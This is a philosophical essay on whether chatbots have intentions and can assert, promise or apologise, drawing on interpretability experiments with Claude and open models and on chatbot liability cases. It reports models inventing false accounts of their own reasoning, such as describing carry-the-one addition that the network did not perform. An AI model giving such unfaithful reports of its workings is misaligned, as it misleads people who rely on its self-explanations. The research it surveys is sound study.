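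Keeling and Street also reject the idea that users simply project a mind onto the Assistant, as the castaway Chuck does with a volleyball called Wilson in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two would have no reason to agree about what Wilson was thinking, since the ball, unlike a chatbot, never does anything to prove either of them wrong. They conclude that, if interpretationism is true, the character plausibly has beliefs, desires and intentions of its own.

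Keeling and Street's argument needs the intentional stance to predict behaviour better than the design stance, and sometimes it doesn't. Users may predict that a chatbot will refuse a dangerous request because they know its makers trained it to, just as they can predict that a ticket barrier will stay shut. But Keeling and Street also describe a user who tells the Assistant off for being condescending. When it slips again later, it apologises profusely. Knowing about their earlier conversation would help someone predict that apology, while knowing the company's policies would hardly help.

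They locate the character in the exchange between the user and one or more models, rather than in any one network. This raises a problem for speaker meaning that they don't discuss. A speaker normally intends to affect someone else. If the traveller's own contributions are part of the mind that intends to inform the traveller, it is less clear how to separate the speaker from the hearer. This may not rule out speaker meaning, since friends also shape each other's intentions as they talk, but each friend has a mind before the conversation starts.

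The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting character is an illusion. A data centre in Vancouver may process one step of a conversation and another in Virginia the next, connected only by the text. Keeling and Street reply that an exact duplicate, with the same memories and dispositions, could carry on the same mental life. Chalmers also accepts that a conversation can move between pieces of hardware. He considers whether we are talking to the model, to a piece of hardware or to a "virtual instance" of the model that several pieces of hardware run in turn. The model's weights don't compute anything by themselves, each piece of hardware serves many users, and a service can switch models mid-conversation, so he prefers the thread, a series of steps, each of which receives the conversation's history from the one before.

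*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports Chalmers's comparison of a thread to an online shopping cart, which is still one cart even though many computers maintain it. The comparison shows that something can be real and persist without staying on one machine. It doesn't show that a thread has intentions, since a shopping cart has none. But if threads have intentions, an intention to tell a traveller about the last train could survive the thread's move from a machine in Vancouver to one in Virginia.

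### Is it make-believe?

If there is no actor behind the character, perhaps we are the ones pretending. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that the text chatbots produced at the time was literally meaningless but had meaning within a game of make-believe. In such a game, a prop is an object that determines what the players should imagine. A banana can serve as Brutus's dagger whatever the farmer who grew it intended, and a chatbot's output can serve as speech even if the machine intended nothing.

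Make-believe can also teach us about the real world. If you hear that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine a boot and learn where to find Crotone. Mallory thinks we learn from chatbots in a similar way, and that users needn't be confused. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought the program could cause delusions in normal people, but Mallory thinks the secretary could have been imagining a therapist while knowing that she was using a program.

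This is a kinder explanation and probably a better one. But anyone who mentions the Italian boot will admit that Italy isn't footwear. Someone who asks a chatbot about the last train may not feel that they are pretending, and may not know whether the chatbot has intentions. The claim that the words are literally meaningless is harder to accept than the rest of the theory. One could hold that the chatbot's sentence is ordinary English, true or false in the usual way, and that users make believe only that somebody means something by it.

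Pretending to be someone doesn't stop a person from meaning what they say. On a heritage railway, a volunteer dressed as a guard from 1943 may tell visitors that the last train leaves at ten. The visitors play along with the talk of rationing, but they also get to the platform by ten, because that is when the train really leaves. The volunteer can play a part and inform them at the same time because the person in the uniform wants them to get home. When a chatbot gives the time of the last train, its user relies on the answer in much the same way. If neither the network nor the character intends to inform anyone, the nearest equivalent to the volunteer may be the company that provides the chatbot, which could be making an assertion through it.

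## What do experiments show about the intentions behind a model's words?

Looking at what happens inside a chatbot before its words appear can help show whether anything intends them. Suppose your friend says "The last train leaves at tent". If you ask, she will tell you she meant "ten". We believe her because we assume that she had "ten" in mind before she spoke, that what she has in mind normally determines what she says, and that she can tell when it hasn't. Researchers need similar evidence about a model. They have to find an inner state that forms before the words, show that it causes them, and show that the system can distinguish words produced this way from accidental ones.

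A station recording also exists before the loudspeaker plays it and causes the sounds, but the loudspeaker can't detect when the wrong recording is playing. Even a system that could detect such errors might lack a communicative intention. Your friend could have "ten" in mind, and notice the slip, while reading the sentence aloud from a pronunciation exercise. On Grice's account, she means something by the sentence only if she also wants a hearer to recognise what she is trying to do.

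### Testing machines as we test people

The philosopher Bonard, in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, starts with ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its code was about 200 lines long, and anyone who read it could see the tricks. When a user typed "mother", for example, it replied with a stock line about the user's family. Nobody can read a modern network or a brain this way, yet we still know that people communicate.

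Bonard therefore proposes to test machines much as psychologists test people. First, we use our best theory to work out which mental capacities human communication requires. Then we find or devise experiments that test whether behaviour exhibits those capacities, and run the experiments on the machine. If it does as well as people do, that is evidence it can genuinely communicate with us. On a broadly Gricean theory, the first step is to ask what it takes to mean something by a sign, follow the principles that guide conversation, share common ground (what the parties take for granted together), know what words literally mean, infer what they leave unsaid, and master concepts.

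In one of Bonard's examples, Adrien asks whether Joe brought any beer to a party, and Pauline answers that he forgot his wallet. ChatGPT-3.5 correctly explained that Joe probably hadn't brought any. But a machine can pass such a test by a shortcut, as image classifiers have identified cows by detecting grass. BERT, an early language model, scored as well as people on a standard test of language understanding until researchers changed the wording slightly, which showed that it had relied on keywords. Block's machine, which only looks up stored conversations, could also pass. Bonard responds that the tests should examine the steps between hearing and replying, and he counts activity inside a brain or a network as behaviour for this purpose.

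This is a sensible programme, but most of the tests he cites examine whether a hearer can understand a speaker. A hearer can work out what Pauline meant without saying anything themselves, and Bonard grants that no existing test settles what it takes to mean something by a sign. To investigate that, we need experiments on models as they produce words.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) at Anthropic tested several versions of Claude. The model read a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and had to answer immediately with the word it thought of. Lindsey then replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread", so that the model appeared to have said it. The next message asked, much as we asked your friend, whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models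 typically said it was an accident.

They were right to, but they could have reached this answer in two ways. A model might reread the sentence about the clock and infer that it was unlikely to have said "bread". Or it might use an internal state left over from before the word appeared, when it was about to say something else. Your friend does something like the second when she remembers that she meant "ten".

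To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey changed the earlier state and left the text alone. Lindsey first recorded the network's activity just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activity for a hundred other words. This gave a pattern of numbers that roughly represents the concept of bread. Lindsey then added this pattern to the network's activity while it processed the sentence about the clock, which came before the replaced answer. If the model only reread the text, the addition should make little difference. But Claude Opus 4.1 now often said that it had meant to say "bread".

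Lindsey ran the test on 50 random pairs of sentences and words, inserting the concept at various strengths and depths in the network. Another Claude model judged whether each reply disowned the word. In one control, Lindsey inserted the concept of some other random word, to check whether any disturbance would make the model more accepting. In another, Lindsey inserted the right concept after the replaced word, while the model was reading the question about it. This late insertion did not have a similar effect, so the concept had to be there before the word. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to check whether the insertion had overwritten what it read.

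The effect was strongest when the insertion came slightly more than halfway through the network's layers. To compare models, Lindsey calculated how far the rate of disowning fell below the rate with no insertion or with a random concept, whichever was lower. The fall was largest in Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4, the most capable models in the study, but many of the others also showed some effect.

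This is good evidence that some models distinguish their own words from accidents partly by checking a state that formed earlier. It doesn't show that the state causes their words, because Lindsey supplied "bread" in every trial. When a model accepted the word as its own, it was claiming a word it had not produced, based on a planted state that it couldn't tell from a real one.

The state might also be less than an intention. Lindsey suggests that a simple mechanism could explain the result by comparing the word on the page with what the network had predicted. Anscombe's detective could likewise be surprised to see margarine in the basket of a shopper he expected to buy butter. But the detective's predictions have no effect on the shopping, whereas the program picks the Assistant's next word from the network's own predictions. So a prediction about the Assistant helps determine what it says,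 as a decision would. However, a shopper who meant to buy butter will also put the margarine back, and the experiment did not test whether a model would correct the word without being asked.

Another limitation of Lindsey's test is that a model could pass it perfectly without having any communicative intentions. People who play a word-association game don't usually mean anything by "bread". They say what comes to mind, and they can tell a slip from a real answer without wanting anyone to believe anything.

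### Invented reasons

When a model accepted the inserted word, it also explained why the word had come to mind. In one of Lindsey's examples, the explanation was plausible and confident. In another, the model began to justify "bread", seemed to find its justification bizarre, and backed off. Both explanations were invented, because the experimenter had supplied both the word and the concept behind it.

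Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another computes the last digit, 5, and the two together give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People explain addition this way, and the model had learned the explanation from them, separately from learning to add.

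One mark of a real intention is that the agent can give a reason that helped cause the action. These results show that we can't test for this by asking the model, because it will produce a reason whether or not that reason affected what it said. They don't rule out an intention behind its words. If Mercier and Sperber are right, people invent most of their reasons too, and a person who misremembers why she mentioned the train may still have meant to mention it.

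But models can sometimes report their inner states accurately. In a related test, Lindsey told the model that on half of the trials a researcher would insert a concept into its activity, and asked whether it noticed one. To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed a concept before naming it, so that it could not infer the insertion from its own words. At the best insertion depth and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. None of the released models falsely reported a concept in 100 trials without an insertion. Inserting concepts also did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole.

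The failure rate was 80 per cent, and some of the failures were odd. When researchers inserted the concept of the ocean, one model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. The successes still suggest that a model can sometimes register a state before the state shows up in its words. But noticing an inserted concept is different from knowing one's own intentions.

A further experiment tested something closer to holding a thought in mind on purpose. Lindsey told models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The pattern for the word was stronger when models were told to think about it, but it was often still present when they were told not to, much as people struggle not to think of something they have just heard mentioned. In Opus 4.1 the pattern faded before the last layer, so it had essentially no effect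 on the sentence. A model can therefore represent a concept that it is not about to express. A chatbot would need this ability to choose Robespierre in the guessing game and keep calling him Marion Starlight.

### Choosing the rhyme first

Planning should be easier to detect in a whole line of text than in one word. In 2025 Anthropic published a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have added one plausible word after another and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led to it.

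The researchers used a tool that breaks a network's activity into components called features, each ideally responding to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a topic. At the line break, before the model had written the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. When they suppressed the features for both rhymes and inserted one for "green", the model became likely to end the line with "green", but only if they made the change at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

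Here an inner state forms before the words and causes them. The model also picks earlier words to suit a later one, which is a modest version of looking for means to an aim. But it did not give up the aim when it had good reason to. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", and the model wrote towards it anyway. This may be an unfair test, because the researchers were forcing the feature on it. More importantly, the aim concerns a word and not a reader. People solving a crossword also choose words to fit others they will write in later, without meaning anything by them.

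Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to repeat the whole study, because the model and the tool are both private. Several groups looked for the same thing in open models in 2026, with mixed results. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, first tightened the definition of planning. They point out that a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on plans nothing, even though its future output is predictable. On their definition, a model plans only if an inner state that represents a later word causes the model to produce both that word and a context that the word fits.

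Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses the words "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that will say "accountant" next needs "an". Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the smallest always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Features for "accountant" were active before the article appeared. Removing such features made the models worse at producing "an", and strengthening them fivefold helped models that had failed. The effect was much weaker when the rest of the network's features were frozen, so the "accountant" features were working through other steps, not just directly raising the probability of "an".

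In couplets, by contrast, these models often identified a rhyme in advance but did not shape the line around it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of both steps in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that probes trained on 1,000 couplets could predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break, and that they did so better in larger models. A successful probe is not enough to show planning by Hanna and Ameisen's standard.

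The most direct challenge comes from *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), which tried Anthropic's intervention on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. It worked at only one position, just before the rhyme (in one case a token earlier), and never at the line break. When Jacopin inserted a rhyme word at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the word usually came out as the first word of the line, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. The features used in the intervention came from a search for components that promote particular words, so the search could have missed a plan stored in some other form. To allow for this, Jacopin also replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a matching poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

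Jacopin describes this as a limit on the original finding, not a refutation, which seems right. The models were perhaps a hundred to a thousand times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the other studies also find less planning in smaller models. Even in Haiku, as Jacopin notes, Anthropic found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems. So we shouldn't assume that a language model has always settled how a sentence will end when it begins one, or that it never has. With the right tools, researchers could check a particular model and sentence, for example to see whether a chatbot has already chosen Robespierre when it gives its first clue about Marion Starlight.

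### What the user wants

Chatbots are hearers as well as speakers, and on Grice's account a hearer has to recognise the speaker's intention. Alex Kwon's *They Infer What You Meant* (July 2026) tested whether users' purposes could be read from models' internal states. It used pairs of messages with identical endings, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one message the user had just said they were proud of the birdhouse, and in the other they had asked for blunt criticism. Kwon trained a probe on seven ways of wording each purpose and tested it on an eighth. The probe's best result was perfect in all six models, while a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. The probe was still right 87 to 95 per cent of the time when users only implied what they wanted, for example by mentioning that the object was a birthday present for their mother.

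Three of the six models often failed to act on this information. When the user wanted the birdhouse admired, they respected the wish in only 57 to 65 per cent of their replies and otherwise offered feedback, while the other three respected it in 82 to 93 per cent. Kwon then altered each network's activity by adding a pattern closely related to the one the probe had found. This raised the three weaker models to between 85 and 98 per cent. In the two models where Kwon compared it with random patterns of the same size, none of the 48 random patterns had as strong an effect. In one model, a plain instruction about what the user wanted worked nearly as well. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for reduced respect for the wish from 65 to 45 per cent.

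Adding the pattern also made two of the models withhold most of the criticism that other users had explicitly requested. Kwon then tried a different contrast, between users who wanted sympathy and users who wanted solutions. The probe could distinguish the two groups, but adding the pattern worked no better than adding a random one.

A user may want a chatbot to admire a birdhouse without meaning that it should, just as your friend may hope for a lift to the station without that being part of what she means. Some of what Kwon calls communicative intent is a wish of this kind, particularly where the user only implies it. Anyone who studies models as speakers could also be misled, because a model can represent a purpose without acting on it. A probe might find "inform the traveller" in the activity of a chatbot that did not intend to inform anyone.

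Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, study the hearer's side without looking inside the network. They say that a model understands what users intend if it responds in the same way to different wordings of one request and differently to different requests. Suppose each answer is a number *v*, rescaled so that the total variance of the answers is 1. That variance then divides into three parts:

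- Intent sensitivity = Var(E[*v* | intent]), the share due to what the user wants.
- Articulation sensitivity = E[Var(E[*v* | wording] | intent)], the share due to how the user words it.
- Model uncertainty = E[Var(*v* | wording)], the variation that remains when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly.

Kunievsky and Evans wrote 24 questions that call for a numerical estimate, on subjects such as transport and personal finance, and made 12 versions of each by changing details such as a person's income. They produced ten wordings of each version by having a model translate it through a series of languages and back into English. Five models gave about 1.8 million answers in all. Differences in what the user wanted accounted for roughly 20 per cent of the variation in answers from the two smallest models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and roughly 50 per cent for the three larger ones. The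 larger models were also more sensitive to wording.

This bears on Goldstein and Levinstein's worry that a model's aims may change when a prompt is reworded. The larger models did worse here than the smaller ones, though the smaller ones weren't steady either, since most of the variation in their answers remained when the prompt stayed the same. The measure also doesn't require a model to have an aim, or even to represent the user's. A ticket machine would have an intent sensitivity of 1 if it charged a different fare for each destination and the same fare however a passenger reached the right screen, even though it wouldn't recognise that anybody wanted anything.

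### Wanting to be recognised

None of these experiments tests whether a model wants a hearer to recognise what it is trying to do. Grice's contrast between the photograph and the drawing suggests how one could. Suppose developers ask an agent to make sure a traveller knows about the last train. The agent can open the railway's timetable on the traveller's screen, which works like the photograph, or it can send a message. In some trials, it learns that the traveller ignores all its messages because they seem to be automatic tests. If the agent cares only about what the traveller believes, it can open the timetable. If it can only send messages, it has to get the traveller to see that this one is a real attempt to tell them something, perhaps by mentioning where they are sitting.

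An agent could do this just by copying how people write when someone has ignored them. Researchers would therefore also need to look inside it for a state that represents whether the traveller has recognised the attempt. They could then change only that state. If the agent stopped explaining itself when the state was set to show that the traveller had understood, and started again when it was set to show a misunderstanding, the state would play much of the role that Grice gave to the intention to be recognised.

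## Can a machine assert, promise or apologise?

Some things people do with words don't depend on Grice's conditions. In poker, to "check" is to stay in the hand without betting. Under the usual rules, a player who says "check" in turn has checked, even if they meant to say "raise". A poker program that displays "check" has checked too, whether or not it intended anything. If asserting is like checking, a chatbot might assert that the last train leaves at ten without having any communicative intention.

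### Saying, doing and bringing about

The philosopher J. L. Austin set out the idea of a speech act in lectures published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*. He began by contrasting utterances that describe the world with utterances that change it. Someone who says "I promise to visit you in Dodoma", in the right circumstances, becomes obliged to go. But he came to think that descriptions change something as well. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, explain that a person who asserts that Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania becomes committed to its being true. Others can accuse that person of error if the claim is false, and of something worse if it is a lie.

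Austin therefore replaced his first distinction with one between three acts that a speaker can perform with a single utterance. When your friend says over dinner that the last train leaves at ten, her locutionary act is uttering words with that meaning. Her illocutionary act is what she does in saying them, which is to assert that the train leaves at ten. Her perlocutionary act is what she brings about by saying them, such as getting you to fetch her coat. "Speech act" now usually means the illocutionary act. A sleeper who mumbles "I promise to visit you" utters a meaningful sentence but makes no promise, and an actor who says "Alas, poor Yorick! I knew him" doesn't assert that he knew anyone called Yorick.

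*The Polite Liar* (2025) holds that a model that writes "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar performs all three acts: it utters the sentence, asserts it and gets the user to rely on it. There are good reasons to accept that the sentence has its ordinary meaning, and users do rely on such sentences. But the claim that the model asserts it needs a separate argument, because someone might also rely on the same sentence mumbled by a sleeping colleague, who would not be asserting it.

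### Rules and intentions

Austin held that every illocutionary act depends on a convention beyond those that give words their meaning. Strawson replied in 1964 that only some do. A priest who pronounces a couple married relies on rules about who must say what, and when. Green and Michel mention the Sunni Muslim practice in which a husband divorces his wife by saying "talaq" three times in front of her, whatever he intends. No such procedure exists for warning someone that the ice is thin, and Strawson explained acts of this kind through speaker meaning. On his account, to assert something is to utter a sentence that means it, and to intend the hearer to believe it by recognising that intention.

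If Strawson is right, a machine can check at poker today but cannot assert anything until it satisfies something like Grice's definition. Tiehen relies on an account of this kind when he argues that language models cannot perform speech acts. He is willing to replace the intention with a less demanding "objective", as Green and Michel propose, because he thinks a model cannot have even an objective about anybody's beliefs. He imagines a church in Murcia whose chatbot writes "Please God, make it rain" when parishioners mention a drought. In his view it has not prayed, because it has no idea that anyone might understand the words and act on them.

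Tiehen reports a study in which GPT-4 correctly answered 93 per cent of questions involving six layers of thoughts about thoughts, compared with 82 per cent for human adults. He concedes that such results, taken at face value, would defeat his argument. He replies that the models have learned how words like "belief" and "desire" go together without learning anything about the states those words stand for. Like the rest of his argument, this reply relies on the disputed claim that nothing can learn about causes from statistics alone.

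He also accepts that his argument may not apply to accounts of assertion that don't require thoughts about minds, and there are independent reasons to want such an account. A student who tells an examiner the date of Waterloo is surely asserting it, although the examiner already believes it. A station employee who reads out the departures is less clearly asserting anything. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) treats reading aloud as a separate kind of act with its own norm. A reader must say what is printed, but needn't know or believe it. An employee who reads "four o'clock" from an out-of-date sheet has read correctly, and any false assertion is the railway's. A chatbot that copies a line from tonight's timetable into its reply resembles this employee. If it adds "so you have time for dessert", the norm of reading doesn't cover the addition, because the timetable doesn't contain it.

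### Keeping score

Other accounts define assertion by the commitment the speaker takes on. Schlangen (2025) quotes a definition from the linguist Stephen Levinson, on which an assertion that *p* is a function from one context to another. In the first context the speaker is not committed to *p*, and in the second the speaker is committed to "the justified true belief that p". The definition doesn't mention what the speaker wants the hearer to think.

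Brandom gives a more detailed account, in which speakers play a game of giving and asking for reasons. Everyone at the dinner table keeps a score for everyone else, recording what each person has committed themselves to and which of these commitments they are entitled to. When your friend says that the last train leaves at ten, you add this to her commitments, along with what follows from it, such as that no train leaves at eleven. You may repeat the claim to another guest and refer any doubts to your friend. If somebody objects that the trains stop at nine on Sundays, your friend has to give a reason, perhaps that she looked it up this afternoon, or withdraw the claim. If she does neither, she loses her entitlement, and you lose yours if you had only her word for it.

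On a commitment account, asserting is partly like checking at poker, because a speaker can't escape her commitment by explaining that she never intended anyone to rely on it. Unlike poker, though, assertion has no rulebook listing the words that commit a speaker, and we don't hold people to what they say in their sleep. The account therefore has to explain who can be committed by what they say.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a chatbot's outputs prompt people to keep score, by attributing claims and assessing them, while the chatbot keeps none. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, adds that models conform to the patterns of reason-giving without following its rules. Adults teach children to speak by treating them as answerable for what they say, whereas training, as Sambrotta describes it, gives a model only regularities about which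 words follow which. He calls a chatbot's statements "degenerate speech acts" because they keep the form of assertions although nobody takes on the commitment.

This account of training is too simple. People also judge a model's replies in posttraining, and a system that learns from statistics may still come to track what follows from what. If a user tells a chatbot that the ten o'clock train is cancelled, the chatbot will usually take back what it said about dessert. Sambrotta could rightly answer that taking a claim back is different from having an obligation to someone to do so. But for Brandom, people acquire such obligations through a practice of treating one another as having them. If so, it isn't obvious why our treating a chatbot as answerable wouldn't give it obligations too.

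### Something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that anything capable of assertion must meet two conditions. It must produce outputs with a descriptive function, which means roughly that the outputs are supposed to be true or informative. And the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. Language models that have only been pretrained fail the first condition, since the function of their outputs is only to be probable. Models fine-tuned for correctness, or for sticking to their sources, may meet the first condition but fail the second.

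Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out what Butlin and Viebahn think it takes to sanction a speaker:

1. The people it talks to keep track of its credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn applied these conditions to LaMDA and Sparrow, chatbots that Google and its sister company DeepMind developed before ChatGPT appeared. People can keep track of how reliable such systems are, and human ratings during training may make the systems sensitive to this. But Butlin and Viebahn thought the systems had no interests, so nothing could be good or bad for them. To show why interests matter, they described a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, yet it seems wrong to say that it asserts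 anything or that pressing the button punishes it.

The verdict on pretrained models still seems right in 2026, since a model that may continue a question about trains with another question isn't supposed to be informing anyone. For finished chatbots, the case for a descriptive function is now stronger wherever training rewards a checkable result and not just a rater's approval. The second condition on sanctions is also easier to meet. LaMDA and Sparrow could respond to lost credibility mainly through further training, but some current products carry information from one conversation to the next, so a user's complaint can affect what that user is told in later conversations.

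Memory does not make lost credibility bad for the chatbot, so the third condition remains the obstacle. Whether that condition is met is least clear for agents with a task. Suppose an agent has to get a traveller home and can act only by sending messages. If the traveller stops believing them, the agent will fail. It therefore needs credibility in a way that the thermometer, which has no further aim that depends on anyone's trust, does not. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that to have interests, a system would probably need to be conscious or to care about some properties of itself or its surroundings. But pursuing an aim may not amount to caring. Green and Michel point out that a heat-seeking missile pursues a goal, and few people would say that a miss was bad for the missile.

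One might also doubt that an asserter must have something to lose. A stranger who tells you the time of the train, and who is leaving the country tonight, loses nothing if you stop believing them. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that the stranger is still the kind of being people can sanction, even if you will never get the chance. Companies are a harder case, because a railway that publishes false timetables loses passengers, and this is bad for the railway even though it isn't conscious. Perhaps it is bad only for the shareholders and staff. But if a company can have interests of its own, an asserter doesn't need a single mind that cares about being caught out.

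### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne think both sides are partly right. They give several reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously. Being informative is arguably part of what chatbots are for. Chatbots also seem to switch between different acts, such as asking, recommending and telling stories. Anyone who complains that a chatbot "hallucinates" assumes it presented a falsehood as fact, and we don't make this complaint about a short story we asked it to write. Finally, chatbots often behave as asserters should, by defending and explaining their claims, not flatly contradicting them, and retracting them when challenged.

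Williams and Bayne consider four objections to the view that chatbots can make assertions. The objections are that chatbots don't understand their words, that they lack beliefs and intentions, that they cannot think about other minds, and that they stand in the wrong relation to the norms of assertion. Williams and Bayne argue that most of these objections show only that chatbots have the relevant capacities in part. People who have been blind from birth have a partial grasp of "red", and a text-trained model may have one too. In two of the LLaMA models, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in the network's activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along these directions made the models treat false statements as true, so these states seem to serve some of the functions of beliefs. Other researchers found patterns of activity that start or interrupt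 a task, such as translating into Spanish, across a wide range of texts. Williams and Bayne suggest that these patterns may serve some of the functions of intentions.

Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots make proto-assertions. When a toddler is asked what she did today and answers "Zoo!", it is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may have only a shaky grasp of the word, of other people's minds and of what she owes her listener. Williams and Bayne compare her to a child taking a few hesitant steps on the way to walking. They don't claim that chatbots closely resemble toddlers, and they think chatbots come nearer than toddlers to understanding the norms of assertion. In their view, the self-cleaning thermometer is not a proto-asserter, because it cannot explain its readings or do anything else on the list. If engineers added those abilities one at a time,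 our reluctance would weaken.

Green and Michel had already objected to degrees of this sort. They doubt that something can be partly a speech act, because promising, asserting and betting are not matters of more or less. But an ability can develop gradually even when each attempt either succeeds or fails, as when someone learns to whistle. Sambrotta objects instead that models lack even an incomplete grasp of the norms of reasoning, because they respond to a different kind of norm, concerning which words occur together. The experiments on truth make his claim hard to accept as it stands, since a network that only matched words would not need a state that tracks truth across many statements.

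Proto-assertion describes a chatbot's abilities well but doesn't settle what follows when the chatbot gets something wrong. If a child says "Zoo!" and the parent later learns that the outing was to a farm, the parent has no complaint against the child. But a traveller who misses the last train because of a chatbot's mistake wants to know whether they can complain, and to whom.

### Speaking for someone else

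In 2013 the philosopher Philip Nickel proposed that responsibility for what machines say lies with people or companies, or else with nobody. Williams and Bayne retell his example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. When she asks for it, the request is her father's. Philosophers call this a proxy speech act, and they call the person the proxy speaks for the principal.

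Green and Michel have developed the idea furthest. A council's spokesperson can announce that the council approves a new bus station, even if the spokesperson voted against it. A tax official in Missouri can write that a resident owes another $198 without the layered intentions that Grice described, because the state is already committed to demanding whatever its tax rules imply. The official only has to act within those commitments. Green and Michel then imagine a German municipality that automates its speeding fines. Its first system, Traffic I, photographs cars and sends out letters demanding 50 euros. The second, RobotCop, patrols the hard shoulder, asks drivers about their circumstances and decides between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. Their argument runs as follows:

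1. Some machines convey information in words as proxies for a principal, and stay within what the principal is already committed to.
2. A machine that does this performs speech acts, provided that it has suitable objectives, even if it doesn't aim to have its objectives recognised.
3. So some machines perform speech acts.

"Some machines" here means machines that engineers could build, since Green and Michel did not claim in 2022 that any existed. They think Traffic I conveys the information but can't have an objective, because it lacks the inner representations this requires. They think RobotCop has these representations, so it can assert and warn on the department's behalf.

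This avoids Tiehen's argument, because a proxy on Green and Michel's account needs no thoughts about anyone's beliefs. Tiehen could be right that a chatbot has no speech acts of its own, even if a railway uses one to tell passengers things. It is less clear that RobotCop's objectives matter. When a driver gets a letter from Traffic I, the municipality has told the driver to pay. RobotCop's extra abilities affect whether the machine also takes part in telling, much as a messenger does, but the municipality is responsible for the fine in both cases.

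In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a British Columbia tribunal in February 2024, a passenger whose grandmother had died had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly replied that passengers could claim the reduction after booking. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The case doesn't fit Green and Michel's account neatly, because the chatbot contradicted the airline's own policy and so did not stay within commitments the airline already had. The airline was still held liable, which suggests that a company can be responsible for a chatbot's statement without having asserted it through a proxy.

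Courts may also separate responsibility from speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the makers of a chatbot service after her teenage son died. The makers argued that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, and allowed most of the claims to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never finally decided the question. "Speech" in American constitutional law differs from a speech act, since it covers music and excludes some promises. But the order shows that a court can let a case about a chatbot's words proceed without first deciding whether anyone was speaking.

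Williams and Bayne have two objections to treating chatbots as proxies. The first is that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no identifiable principal. When someone asks one about the Thermidorian Reaction, no person or company has taken a position for it to convey. They take the second from Butlin and Viebahn, who distinguish two kinds of proxy. A proxy who reads from a script is only a channel for the principal's assertion, and treating a chatbot this way makes it too much like a talking clock. A proxy with freedom to interpret the principal makes assertions about what the principal thinks, and so needs all the abilities that critics say chatbots lack. The first objection does not apply to the many chatbots that companies put on their websites to answer customers, and the second is less convincing for these chatbots. A railway can authorise a chatbot to reword its timetable, which allows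 more flexibility than a script but does not turn the chatbot's answers into reports of what the railway believes.

### When nobody is answerable

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that even a chatbot with an owner can leave us with nobody to hold responsible. He imagines Alexa 2.0, an assistant that runs a household and keeps learning from its user for a year or more after purchase. If the user orders chocolate through it and gets socks, Amazon owes an apology, because the contract was with Amazon. But suppose the user asks it to turn on the oven at six, it agrees, and the food is still cold when the user comes home. Amazon's technicians find no fault and point out that the product is still learning. They cannot say why it failed or make it learn faster. Löhr concludes that Amazon is responsible for selling a working device but not for this failure to turn on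 the oven as agreed.

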